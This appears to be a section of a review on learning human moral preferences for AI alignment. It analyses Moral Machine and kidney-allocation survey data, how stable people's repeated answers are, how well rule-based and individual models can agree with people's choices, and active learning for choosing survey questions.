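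In the accuracy test, Kim and colleagues trained the model on each respondent's first eight choices and predicted the same person's remaining five. This gave their model an advantage over Steed and Williams' forests, which received only the features of the dilemma. The forests, however, had the advantage of more training data. Kim and colleagues trained on at most 128 respondents at a time, or 1,024 choices, compared with 424,419 choices for the forests.

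One of Kim and colleagues' own benchmarks, an additive model with the same features but a single set of weights for everybody, would be a fairer comparison for the rules. The full model outperformed it, and Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the individual weights. Some of the eight points therefore probably reflect information about the respondent rather than a defect in the rules. If respondents had stated their own rules, researchers could have checked each person's rules against that person's choices, which would be the closest equivalent to Kim and colleagues' test. The sixteen rules can't be used this way because they were derived from worldwide averages.

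Kim and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities tracked how difficult people found a dilemma. Among 1,727 American respondents, people took longer to choose when the model gave swerving a probability close to 50%. This is modest evidence that the weights reflect something about how people decide, as well as which option they pick.

### Using a neural network to find missing rules

Designers who write rules by hand can look for what they left out in the cases where the rules fail most badly, but in a very large dataset many of these cases are flukes. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) gives an example from the Moral Machine data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so. Revising a model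 to fit the first result would mean fitting an error in the data.

Their solution was to compare the simple model with a neural network instead of with the raw choices. Suppose f is the true tendency of respondents in each dilemma, g is the simple model's prediction, and the recorded choices y equal f plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared error of the simple model is then:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

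Researchers want to find the first term on the right, but the noise can obscure it. A network trained on enough data averages out most of the noise, so where the network and the simple model disagree, the simple model is more likely to be missing something predictable.

Agrawal and colleagues applied this to 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. They started with an additive model with 22 weights, one for each of the 20 characters and two for penalties, which applied to groups that the car could save only by swerving and to groups crossing illegally. They then repeatedly looked for the dilemmas where the model and the network disagreed most, described in words what those dilemmas had in common, and added a feature for it to the model.

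| Model | Agreement on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both together | 75.6% |
| Plus the website's six contrasts, such as young against old | 76.0% |
| Plus further contrasts, such as doctors against others | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| Plus combinations of three features | 76.8% |
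| Neural network | 76.8% |

The first missing rule was to save humans before animals. In some dilemmas, the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. The model with 22 weights penalized the person for crossing illegally and for being in the car's path, and together these penalties outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one such dilemma, the model predicted that 66% of respondents would kill the person, but only 25% did. The network predicted 24%. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people apply this rule regardless of the signal or the car's direction, so they added it as a separate feature that applies only when the choice is between humans and animals.

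A simple vote among the rules would tend to make the same mistake. "Save humans" favors the person, but "spare those crossing legally" and "stay on course" both favor the animal, so the animal wins two to one unless other rules change the count. Respondents instead treat "save humans" as overriding the other two rules.

Later rounds produced subtler rules, and Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new experiments on Mechanical Turk, with predictions registered in advance. Participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than other people, so the principle about humans and animals needed an exception. Participants also seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was crossing with them. Three of the four predicted differences for this rule were significant. The third rule applied when there was no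 crossing signal and participants had to choose between a man and a woman, or between a large person and an athlete. If the car was heading for the man or the large person, participants treated that person almost as if they were crossing illegally. They did not treat women or athletes in the car's path this way. All four predicted differences were significant. Few respondents would probably state this last rule, which looks more like a bias than a principle.

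Together, these additions raised agreement by only 1.2 points, from 75.6% to 76.8%, even though one of them corrected a model that had been wrong about which option most respondents chose in life-and-death choices between people and animals. Agreement over a large mixed set of dilemmas is evidently a poor test of whether a set of rules is complete, because a serious error in an uncommon type of case hardly changes the overall percentage.

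The figures also cast some doubt on the 69.8% that Steed and Williams used as their benchmark. An additive model with 22 weights did almost six points better, and the amount of training data doesn't explain this, since Agrawal and colleagues' additive models performed nearly as well on small samples. Part of the difference may come from the dilemmas, which excluded passengers, and part from Steed and Williams' filled-in values. But their random forest may also have been a weak learner. Its trees could grow to any depth, so they could fit the quirks of individual answers, and averaging 100 trees removes only some of this overfitting. The forest trained on rules avoided the problem because a rule always produces the same answer to the same dilemma. The rules might have trailed a stronger supervised model by more than three points.

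No model could predict every choice correctly, because respondents gave different answers to the same dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues estimated a maximum accuracy of 80.4% by predicting the more popular answer to each dilemma. The real limit is probably lower, because they determined the popular answers from the same choices they were predicting. For example, if only one person saw a dilemma, that person's answer was always predicted correctly.

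### Language models and the human averages

Researchers now put the same dilemmas to language models, which nobody trained on these choices specifically. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of models with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most answered 10,000 generated dilemmas, and the slower reasoning models answered 5,000. Takemoto calculated the nine average effects for each model and measured how far they were from the human ones:

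D = √((m_1 − h_1)² + … + (m_9 − h_9)²)

Here m_k is the model's effect for factor k and h_k is the human effect. Larger models were closer to people on average, but ten times as many parameters reduced the distance by only about 21%, so halving it would take roughly a thousandfold increase. Model size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than others of the same size, especially among smaller models.

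The distance compares averages, so a model can score better on it while agreeing with respondents less often. A model that always spares the younger group in age dilemmas has an effect of 1 for age, far from the human 0.49, yet it agrees with respondents 74.5% of the time. A second model that spares the younger group in a random 74.5% of these dilemmas matches the human effect exactly but agrees with respondents only 62% of the time (0.745² + 0.255²). The second model is better by Takemoto's measure, even though its answers are partly arbitrary and the first model follows a rule that anyone could read and dispute.

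A single number also doesn't show which factors the model gets wrong. A model that is off by 0.1 on all nine factors has a distance of 0.3, and so does a model that matches people on eight factors and is off by 0.3 on the ninth. If the ninth factor is whether to stay on course or swerve, that error could turn respondents' slight preference for staying on course into a clear preference for swerving. An error of that size on a factor such as gender or social status would matter much more to the people affected.

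Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance means better moral judgment in practice, and that the human averages come mostly from Western respondents. A model could move closer to the worldwide average on age while moving away from respondents in countries where the preference for the young is weakest. Takemoto also argues that there are far too many possible dilemmas for models to have memorised the answers. That rules out memorising individual cases, but the nine averages have been public since 2018, and a model could have learned from articles about the Moral Machine that people prefer to save the young.

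## Choices about kidney patients, with reasons

Respondents to the kidney survey wrote down how they had decided, so Steed and Williams could read their rules directly. They had to guess which rules respondents would have given for self-driving cars. The kidney survey is also small enough that we can count what each rule contributes to the results.

### The survey

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy ought to consider. Age was named by 80 of them, health behaviour such as diet or drinking by 53, and general health by 44. The next most common attribute, having dependents, came up only 18 times. The instructions used age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

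The researchers gave each of the top three attributes two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. The researchers chose 30 rather than 20 as the younger age so that the young heavy drinkers would not also be breaking the law.

A new group of 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients in random order, making 8,092 choices. The instructions described both patients as compatible with the kidney, from the same neighbourhood and on the waiting list for the same length of time. Half the respondents saw the patients in each pair in the opposite order, which made almost no difference.

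After the last pair, respondents explained their strategy in their own words. The instructions had told them beforehand to choose carefully because "you will be asked about the reasons for your choices later". Some may have settled on a rule early and stuck to it so that they would have something to report. The survey may therefore overstate how closely people follow rules when they don't expect to explain their choices.

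### Scores for eight patients

Freedman and colleagues summarised the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, in which a patient's chance of being chosen depends on the ratio of two scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. When every patient meets every other equally often, these are the scores that give each patient *i* as many expected wins as they actually had:

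wins_i = 289 × Σ p_i / (p_i + p_j), summed over the seven other patients *j*

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
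| 30, heavy drinker, skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The model reproduces each patient's total number of wins, but its prediction for a particular pair can be far off. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), an undergraduate thesis on the same survey, gives the counts for all 28 pairs. Between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old light drinker, both otherwise healthy, the model gives the younger patient a 60% chance of being chosen, close to the actual 62% (180 of 289). If the younger patient also has skin cancer, the model gives them a 34% chance, but 52% of respondents (151 of 289) chose them.

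The error comes from reducing all of a patient's results to one score. The young heavy drinker with cancer lost to the same patient without cancer by 33 votes to 256, and to the same patient with lighter drinking by 9 to 280. If two people are identical except that one has cancer, even someone who thinks cancer hardly matters has little reason to choose the one with cancer, so a lopsided vote doesn't have to mean that respondents saw a huge difference between the patients. The model treats near-unanimity as a large difference in value, which lowers the patient's score in every other comparison.

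A single set of scores also hides disagreement between respondents. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, refitted the same answers with a model that lets the weights on youth, light drinking and good health differ between people. The model uses each person's 28 answers together to estimate the average weights and how they vary across the population. Freedman's motivating example is that some respondents preferred the young heavy drinker to an otherwise identical light drinker, but only 11 did. Since 14 chose the worst-off of the eight patients over the best-off, many of these answers may be mistakes. The 180–109 split between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker is much better evidence that people disagree.

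### From explanations to rankings

Steed and Williams coded each explanation by hand as a ranking of six rules, allowing ties. The six were the three common rules and their opposites, such as "choose the older patient". They left out 35 respondents (about 12% of the sample) who gave no strategy or whose strategy matched none of the six. Some of these people may have had reasons that don't fit a simple rule, but the published figures don't separate them from people who wrote nothing. Steed and Williams also don't report whether a second person coded the answers independently, as Freedman and colleagues did when they sorted attributes into categories.

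They then calculated a *Borda count* for each rule, which gives the rule more points the higher a respondent ranks it, and averaged the counts across respondents. The table compares these averages with how often each rule matched respondents' choices. The last column is a recount from the totals in Freedman's thesis and does not appear in either paper.

| Rule | Average Borda count | Agreement, as published | Agreement, recounted |
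|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the younger patient | 3.42 | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| Choose the patient who drinks less | 2.71 | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Choose the patient with no other health problems | 2.10 | 61.0% | 66.2% |

None of the opposite rules averaged more than 0.19. For the health rule, the recount differs from the published figures by about five points, perhaps because Steed and Williams measured agreement for only some of the respondents. The order of the rules is the same in all three columns.

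Rules that rank higher in people's explanations therefore match more of their choices. But a rule's overall agreement depends on both how many people accept its direction and how much weight they give it. In the four pairs where the patients differed only in drinking, 95.6% of choices went to the lighter drinker. Where they differed only in age, 93.4% went to the younger patient. Respondents agreed slightly more about drinking than about age, yet when the two conflicted, about 63% of choices went to the younger patient, who drank more.

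### Where the percentages come from

Steed and Williams trained a random forest on the unweighted votes of the three rules, using a label model to break ties, and it matched 81.1% of respondents' choices. When they weighted the rules by their Borda counts instead, agreement rose to 85.6%. A fully supervised forest reached 86.0%, and the Freedman model reached 85.8%. They conclude that rules weighted by popularity match people's choices about as often as a model trained on those choices.

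The counts in Freedman's thesis almost completely explain these figures. The following arithmetic is not in any of the papers, but it uses only the three rules and the 28 totals.

| How the rules vote | Pairs | Choices matching the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Only one rule applies | 12 | 92.8% |
| Two or three rules apply and agree | 7 | 94.8% |
| Two rules against one | 3 | 69.1% |
| One rule against one | 6 | 50.0% with coin flips, 70.1% if the more popular rule wins |
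| All pairs | 28 | 81.6% with coin flips, 85.9% if the more popular rule wins |

The Borda weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, are 1, 0.79 and 0.61. Like weights based on accuracy, they change the label only in the six ties, where they raise agreement from 50% to 70%. This raises agreement across the whole survey by 4.3 points, close to the 4.5 that Steed and Williams found.

Popularity therefore determines only the order of the three rules, out of six possible orders. The rest comes from the rules' directions, which were easy to guess. Before the survey, Freedman and colleagues labelled the value of each attribute that they expected people to prefer, and they were right about all three. With those labels and a coin flip for each tie, they could have reached about 81.6% agreement without asking anybody to compare patients or explain a strategy.

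The closeness of the other three figures is also not very impressive. Because respondents disagreed with each other, a method that gives one fixed answer per pair can match at most 86.1% of the choices, by always picking the more popular patient. The Freedman model and the popularity-weighted vote pick the same patient in all 28 pairs, and differ from the more popular choice in only one. Both should therefore score 85.9%, and the published scores of 85.8% and 85.6% probably differ from that only because of which respondents were in the test samples. With a maximum of 86.1%, the supervised forest had almost no room to do better.

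### Why the rules' votes could not supply the order

A label model can't learn from these votes which rules deserve more weight, because the survey's design makes the rules agree exactly as often as they disagree. If the age and drinking rules agree on a pair of patients, swapping the two patients' drinking habits produces another pair in the survey on which the rules disagree, because only the drinking rule's vote changes. Swapping again restores the original pair, so every agreement has exactly one matching disagreement.

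The same argument applies to any two features in a survey that includes every combination of values. When two rules based on different features both vote, they agree half the time, whether respondents care about both features, one or neither, so the votes would be the same even if all 289 people had put cancer first.

The tie-breaking weights in the 81.1% model were therefore arbitrary. Agreement would have been 85.9% if the label model had put the rules in the best order, and 77.3% if it had put them in the worst, with health first and age last. The average over all six orders is 81.6%, so Steed and Williams' result, an average over 50 runs, is about what we would expect if the order varied randomly from run to run.

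The problem would remain with real patients. Older people tend to have more health problems, so the age and health rules would usually agree. A label model would count this agreement as evidence that both rules are accurate, even though the agreement would only reflect how illness varies with age.

People's explanations can supply the missing order because they contain information about priorities that the patients' features don't. Steed and Williams also found that the popularity-weighted model needed fewer respondents than the supervised one to reach its final level of agreement, which makes sense because it only has to learn the order of three rules. However, everyone who explained a strategy had just answered all 28 questions, so they may have been summarizing choices they remembered making. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would state the same rules without making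 the comparisons first.

The survey of 100 people gives some evidence that they would. Those participants saw no pairs of patients and named age most often, then health behaviour, then general health. Ranking the rules by these counts would have given the same 28 labels as the Borda counts. The evidence is limited because the instructions had mentioned age, and because "health behaviour" covers much more than drinking. It is still better evidence for the shortcut than the 85.6%, because these people had not made any choices that their answers could describe.

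### Age first, or a weighted sum?

One respondent, whose explanation Steed and Williams quote as typical, said they chose the younger patient and considered drinking only if the ages were equal. Adding health as the last tie-breaker makes this a lexicographic rule that settles every pair. It disagrees with the popularity-weighted vote on only one of the 28 pairs. Between a young heavy drinker with skin cancer and an old light drinker without it, the rule picks the younger patient and the weighted vote picks the older one.

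Respondents split 151 to 138 in favour of the younger patient in this pair. The lexicographic rule therefore matches 13 more choices than the weighted vote, for an agreement of 86.1% rather than 85.9%, which is the most that any fixed set of answers can achieve. But if people were evenly divided on this pair, a gap at least this large would occur by chance almost half the time, so the survey gives no real reason to prefer either rule as a summary of the whole group.

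The difference matters more for individual respondents. The weighted vote here chooses the older patient, even for anyone who wrote in the survey that they always chose the younger one. This is partly a result of the Borda count. With six rules, the usual scoring gives five points for first place, four for second and three for third. Even if every respondent had ranked age first, drinking second and health third, drinking and health together would still outvote age. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, age would have outweighed the other two combined, as the stated rule requires.

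The counts also suggest that most respondents gave one feature more weight than the other two combined. In the three pairs that set a single advantage against two, 151 respondents chose the patient whose only advantage was youth, 92 chose the one whose only advantage was light drinking, and 25 chose the one whose only advantage was not having cancer. A respondent who weighs the features consistently and sees all three as advantages can make at most one of these choices, because two features can't each outweigh the other two combined. If everyone answered this way, 268 of the 289 respondents had one feature that outweighed the other two. If about 5% of answers were mistakes, roughly the rate at which people chose the patient with no advantages over the one with all three, the estimate falls to about 250.

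This fits Steed and Williams' observation that respondents usually described a ranked series of rules. It doesn't prove that people decided this way, and more data from these 28 pairs couldn't settle the question, because someone who adds up weights of 4, 2 and 1 makes the same choices as someone who looks at age first and stops there if the patients' ages differ.

### What 28 pairs can and cannot show

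The survey is good evidence that people's stated priorities match the direction and order of their choices as a group, but it is a weak test of whether a set of rules represents the people who supplied them. For example, the popularity-weighted vote gives age the most weight, but it would still match 25 of the 28 choices (89%) of a respondent who always puts drinking first, then age, then health. That is better than its average across respondents. Most pairs don't require a choice between priorities, so the vote can get someone's main priority wrong and still match most of their choices. It matches 94% of choices in the 19 pairs where the rules don't conflict but, even with popularity weights, only 70% in the nine where they do.

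The form of the rule would matter much more with more features. With three two-valued features, a lexicographic rule and an equally weighted vote give opposite answers on one pair in 28. With ten, they would do so on about 22% of all pairs, without counting ties in the vote as opposite answers. In their talk slides, Steed and Williams list performance with more numerous or complex features as an open question, and we can't predict the answer from the kidney results.

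Using more values for each feature would also matter. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that refusing to trade one feature against another is unreasonable mainly when the differences are very small. Many people can hold that the younger patient should be chosen, whatever else is true, when the gap is 40 years, but presumably few would let age override five drinks a day if the patients were 30 and 31. The survey contains no small gaps, so it particularly favours simple ranked rules. The order of the rules also depends on the values the researchers picked. They used skin cancer in remission, and a more serious illness might have moved health above drinking.

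The three rules also cover every pair only because the researchers built the patients from those three features. Eighteen people in the first survey wanted to consider dependents, but no patient in the second had any, so rules that ignored dependents could still cover every pair. Respondents also had to choose a patient each time, even in the pair that divided them almost evenly. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, report that language models, unlike people, rarely express indecision about such cases, even when they can opt for a coin flip. Some of the 289 respondents might have preferred a coin flip. If so, a rule that abstained on that pair would have represented them better than either of the rules that chose a patient.

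## Asking the same people again: how much agreement is possible

Respondents in the kidney survey judged each pair of patients only once. When a rule disagreed with one of their answers, the rule may have been wrong about that person, or the person might have answered differently the next day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions repeatedly over two weeks to measure how often their answers changed.

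The researchers ran two online studies, each with up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons between kidney patients. Most of the patients had randomly generated features, but the same six comparisons appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the six and designed the other three to divide people. They also varied the patients' positions and the order of the features to make participants less likely to recognise a question.

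In one contested comparison from Study Two, patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and patient B would gain 20. A also had one more elderly dependent and a healthier weight. But B had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week instead of 10. About 63% of the answers favoured A.

Many participants dropped out, and the analysis covers only those who gave at least 300 answers (19 of 30 in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two). People who keep returning for two weeks may be more careful than those who leave, so answers to an ordinary survey could be less stable than these studies found.

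### Which answers change

*Response stability* is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible value is 50%. In Study Two, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three uncontested comparisons and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three contested ones. Only one comparison in Study One really divided people, and its stability was 89.7%. These figures are in line with earlier work cited by Boerstler and colleagues, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their answer to trolley-type dilemmas.

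Individual participants varied widely around these averages. On each contested comparison, between 15 and 23 participants in Study Two never changed their answer, while three or four answered almost at random. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered the same question differently. Participants in Study Two had to confirm every choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them, so there were probably few misclicks. On the contested comparisons, people also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in the most evenly divided one.

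The number of differing features doesn't explain the instability either. In one uncontested comparison, the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the contested ones, yet stability was 99.0%. How close the two patients were in the person's own view predicted stability better. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by fitting an additive model to each participant's choices and calculating the gap between the two patients' scores. On the contested comparisons, people with larger gaps were more stable (a correlation of 0.43). This is partly because the repeated answers helped determine the scores, so a person who keeps switching between two patients will tend to get similar scores for them.

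*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, avoided this problem by estimating each person's scores from only the comparisons that were not repeated. Answers to close calls were still less stable. The study analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, comparing patients described by eight features. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Conflict between the features evidently affects stability more than their number does. In two of the repeated comparisons, the patients differed in all eight features, but seven of them favoured the same patient. In another two, the patients differed in only four features, split two against two, and people changed their answers more often.

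### Comparing models from different sessions

The six repeated comparisons are only a small sample of the choices people might face. Boerstler and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. If a person decides the same way on Monday and Thursday, the two models' predictions should mostly match.

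They would not agree completely, because each model learns from at most 60 answers and the random comparisons differ between sessions. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated a decider who always applies the same rule. In Study One, it gave the kidney to the patient with more dependents. If the patients tied, it compared their drinking, then criminal record, then life gained. This is a lexicographic rule, like those many respondents described in the earlier kidney survey. The table shows the average agreement between models fitted by logistic regression, a standard way of estimating an additive model.

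| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated decider, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 79.9% | 77.7% |

Models of the same person disagreed on 15.2% of comparisons in Study One. Models of the simulated decider disagreed on 9.7% because of estimation error, since its rule never changed. If estimation error was about as large for real people, it accounts for roughly 64% of their models' disagreement in Study One and 62% in Study Two (10.7 of 17.3 points). The remaining six points or so in each study would come from the participants' own inconsistency. This split is rough because estimation error may be different for people who weigh several features about equally.

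Boerstler and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that participants change their decision-making model between sessions. It could also have a simpler cause, which is that participants have fixed priorities but answer close calls somewhat randomly. Each session's model would then be fitted to slightly different data, so a participant's models would differ from each other more than the simulated decider's do.

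The researchers were surprised that models of the same person from different sessions agreed only about five points more than models of different people. But the comparison was uneven, because each model in the same-person row used one session, while each model in the different-people row used all of a participant's sessions. The different-people models therefore had up to ten times as much data and much less estimation error. In Study One, the highest agreement between two different people's models was 96.7%, above the simulated decider's highest agreement with itself (91.7%). Comparing single sessions from different people would probably have lowered the agreement between them and widened the gap.

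### How high agreement can go

Suppose a person faced with a given comparison picks A with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. A model that predicts A is right with probability p, and a model that predicts B is right with probability 1 − p. Switching between the two predictions can't do better than always making the better one, so:

highest possible agreement = max(p, 1 − p)

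Two of the person's own answers match if both are A or both are B:

chance that two answers match = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a two-choice question with probability p = 0.85. A perfect model of this person, which always predicts their usual answer, would agree with them 85% of the time. The person would agree with themselves only 74.5% of the time when asked twice, because either answer may differ from their usual one.

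Response stability is a slightly high estimate of the first figure, because researchers decide which answer counts as the usual one after seeing the data. Someone who flipped a coin for all 20 presentations in Study Two would have an average stability of about 59%, or about 66% with only six presentations. Stability figures from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not strictly comparable.

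A single rule for everybody can match at most the share of answers that went to the more popular patient, as in the earlier kidney survey. For the three contested comparisons in Study Two, these shares were 63.2%, 52.9% and 71.9%, an average of about 63%. A separate prediction for each person could reach about 87%, the average stability. So of the 37 points that a single rule must lose, about 24 come from people who consistently disagree with each other and 13 from people who change their own answers.

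On the uncontested comparisons, both limits are about 99%. A survey's designers can therefore move the highest possible score a long way just by changing the mix of questions:

| Share of contested comparisons | Limit for one rule for everybody | Limit for a separate model of each person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| A quarter | 90% | 96% |
| Half | 81% | 93% |
| All | 63% | 87% |

The respondents and their views are the same in every row, so their views can't explain the differences between rows. This is why the rules' higher match rate in the kidney survey (about 86% of choices, compared with 67% in the self-driving car survey) doesn't show that rules suit kidney allocation better. The kidney survey included many pairs in which one patient had every advantage, and nearly everyone chose that patient.

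### Wavering or a change of mind

These limits assume that p stays the same. If someone chose A throughout the first week and B throughout the second, their stability would be 50%, the same as for someone answering at random. But a model updated after the first week could predict nearly all of their later answers. Comparing repeats within a session with repeats across sessions could help distinguish a change of mind from random answering. Study Two contained both kinds of repeat, but the published stability figures combine them.

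Keswani and colleagues found some sign of gradual change. Agreement between a person's session models fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so time explains little of the instability over these few days. Changes over months could be larger.

Keswani and colleagues also found that the people with the most stable answers relied increasingly on their most important feature in later sessions. These participants may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have got tired and started taking shortcuts. A designer should use the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

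Someone may sincerely say that they put waiting time first, then depart from that rule in one close call out of eight. The rule would match 87.5% of their answers, but it might describe their considered view better than the one answer it misses.

### What a one-off survey would need

If each person judges a dilemma only once, researchers can calculate the highest agreement possible for a single rule applied to everyone, but not for models fitted to each person. When answers split 63–37, individual models could predict every answer if 63% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, but no model could be expected to do better than 63% if everyone has a 63% chance of choosing A. Researchers can't tell which is the case from the kidney survey, or from the Moral Machine data unless enough visitors happened to judge the same dilemma more than once.

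Getting the missing information requires asking at least some people the same questions again. The repeated questions should include contested and uncontested ones in the same proportions as the full survey, or the resulting limit will apply to a different mix. The repeats should also come some time after the first answers, because people asked again within minutes can simply remember what they said. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), participants judged everyday dilemmas from Reddit, then judged them again after a short task. Only 5.3% of these judgments changed or became less confident, even though the researchers had deliberately included many controversial dilemmas. On the contested kidney comparisons, the published spread of individual stability implies that about 19% of pairs of answers from the same person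 would differ. Part of that gap may come from the different topics, and part from participants remembering their first answers.

People's second answers also depend on what they learn after giving the first. When Chen and colleagues showed other participants how Reddit users had divided on the dilemma, the 5.3% rose to 15.9%. A retest after a public debate about kidney allocation would therefore measure the debate's influence as well as ordinary wavering.

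A single repeat narrows the limit to a range. If a share r of two-option answers match the second time, the highest possible agreement for individual models is between:

r and (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The lower end applies if some people guess and the rest never waver, and the upper end applies if everybody wavers equally on every question. Asking the same people more times would show which is closer to the truth.

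*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, includes a retest. On average across 17 tasks, 81.7% of people's answers matched their earlier ones. The dataset is meant for building "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person based on their earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic twins were right 71.7% of the time, or 87.7% of the retest figure. That percentage can be misleading, because the retest figure is not a ceiling on accuracy. If all the questions had offered two options, the highest possible accuracy in predicting each person's answers would be between 81.7% and 89.8%, and the twins would have achieved between 80% and 88% of it.

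A retest also helps researchers tell which errors they could fix. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) compared twins with people on 68 questions from the same dataset. Twins tended to do worse on the questions where people were less consistent with themselves (a correlation of 0.62), so some of the twins' errors on those questions were probably unavoidable.

### One model for each person, or one for everybody

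*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) found only small differences in accuracy between individual and group models, even though individual models have a higher limit on contested comparisons. The paper used what appears to be the same ten-session data. Across three types of classifier, individual models were right 91.5% to 91.9% of the time on the first dataset, and group models 90.0% to 91.5%. On the second dataset, individual models were more accurate with two of the classifiers, but with the third the group model was right 90.9% of the time and individual models 89.9%.

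Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models are better, but their group model probably did not apply a single rule to everybody. Its inputs seem to have included details such as the participant's city, time zone and response time as well as the patients' features. With only 30 people in one dataset and 80 in the other, a classifier could use these details to tell many of them apart and learn their separate preferences.

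The agreement between different people's models supports this suspicion. The formula for repeated answers also works for answers from different people. If two people's models agree on 77.7% of comparisons, as in Study Two, giving everyone the same answer to each comparison can match their models at most about 87% of the time on average. The group models on the second dataset scored between 87.0% and 90.9%. Estimation error makes the 87% somewhat too low, but the real limit should be lower than calculated because people waver.

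Adding each participant's stability as an input to the group model changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points in either direction, and the largest change was a decrease.

Keswani and colleagues found a clearer advantage for individual models. They trained small neural networks on each person's choices and compared them with GPT-2, an early language model that they trained further on everyone's choices combined. GPT-2 made more errors for both stable and unstable participants. But the models differ in much more than whose choices they learned from, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of treating people separately. A fairer test would train the same kind of model both ways, using only the patients' features.

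Among the individual models, one type of network had an error rate 16 points higher for people whose answers and session models were both relatively unstable than for people who were stable on both measures. Some of this gap is the unavoidable error described above. The unstable participants also tended to use more features, which would make their preferences harder to learn from the same number of answers.

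More sophisticated models of individuals have brought little improvement. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) took data from 55 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants and fitted ten standard types of model, plus a new type that learns how each person simplifies a feature before comparing patients. The new type was right 90% of the time in both studies, and plain logistic regression was right 90% and 89% of the time. Several quite different methods reached about the same accuracy, as we would expect if most of the remaining errors came from participants wavering. The methods might also share a limitation, such as too little data.

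For one participant, the new model suggested that having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression showed neither pattern. Yet the new model was right 78% of the time for this person and logistic regression 76%, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs.

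Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-authored all the studies of repeated kidney choices described here. Some of them reuse the same participants, so they are not independent replications.

### Choosing questions when the answers move

Instability also complicates the usual way of shortening a survey. In *active learning*, a program fits a model after each answer and uses it to choose the most informative next question. One version picks the comparison closest to the model's dividing line, where its prediction of which patient the person would choose is least certain. These questions show the most about how someone weighs one feature against another, but they are also close calls, which people answer least consistently.

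Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with unstable preferences and compared active learning with random question selection. A Bayesian version of active learning, which tracks uncertainty about the person's preferences, needed fewer questions than random selection even when the simulated answers became noisier as the two options got closer in value.

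Larger changes were harder to handle, as in some simulations where the person's priorities changed partway through the survey. With few features, the Bayesian version of active learning recovered quickly and overtook random selection. With many features and a drastic change, both versions did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, because they kept choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

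Active learning also lost its advantage when the program assumed a form of reasoning very different from the person's. If someone follows a short series of yes-or-no tests and the program can only fit weighted sums, even well-chosen questions can only help it find the closest weighted sum. This could matter for people who use thresholds.

These results come from simulated people, so they show which kinds of instability would be harmful but not how common they are. A real survey could measure that by repeating a few early questions near the end, although this would use up some of the time active learning was supposed to save.

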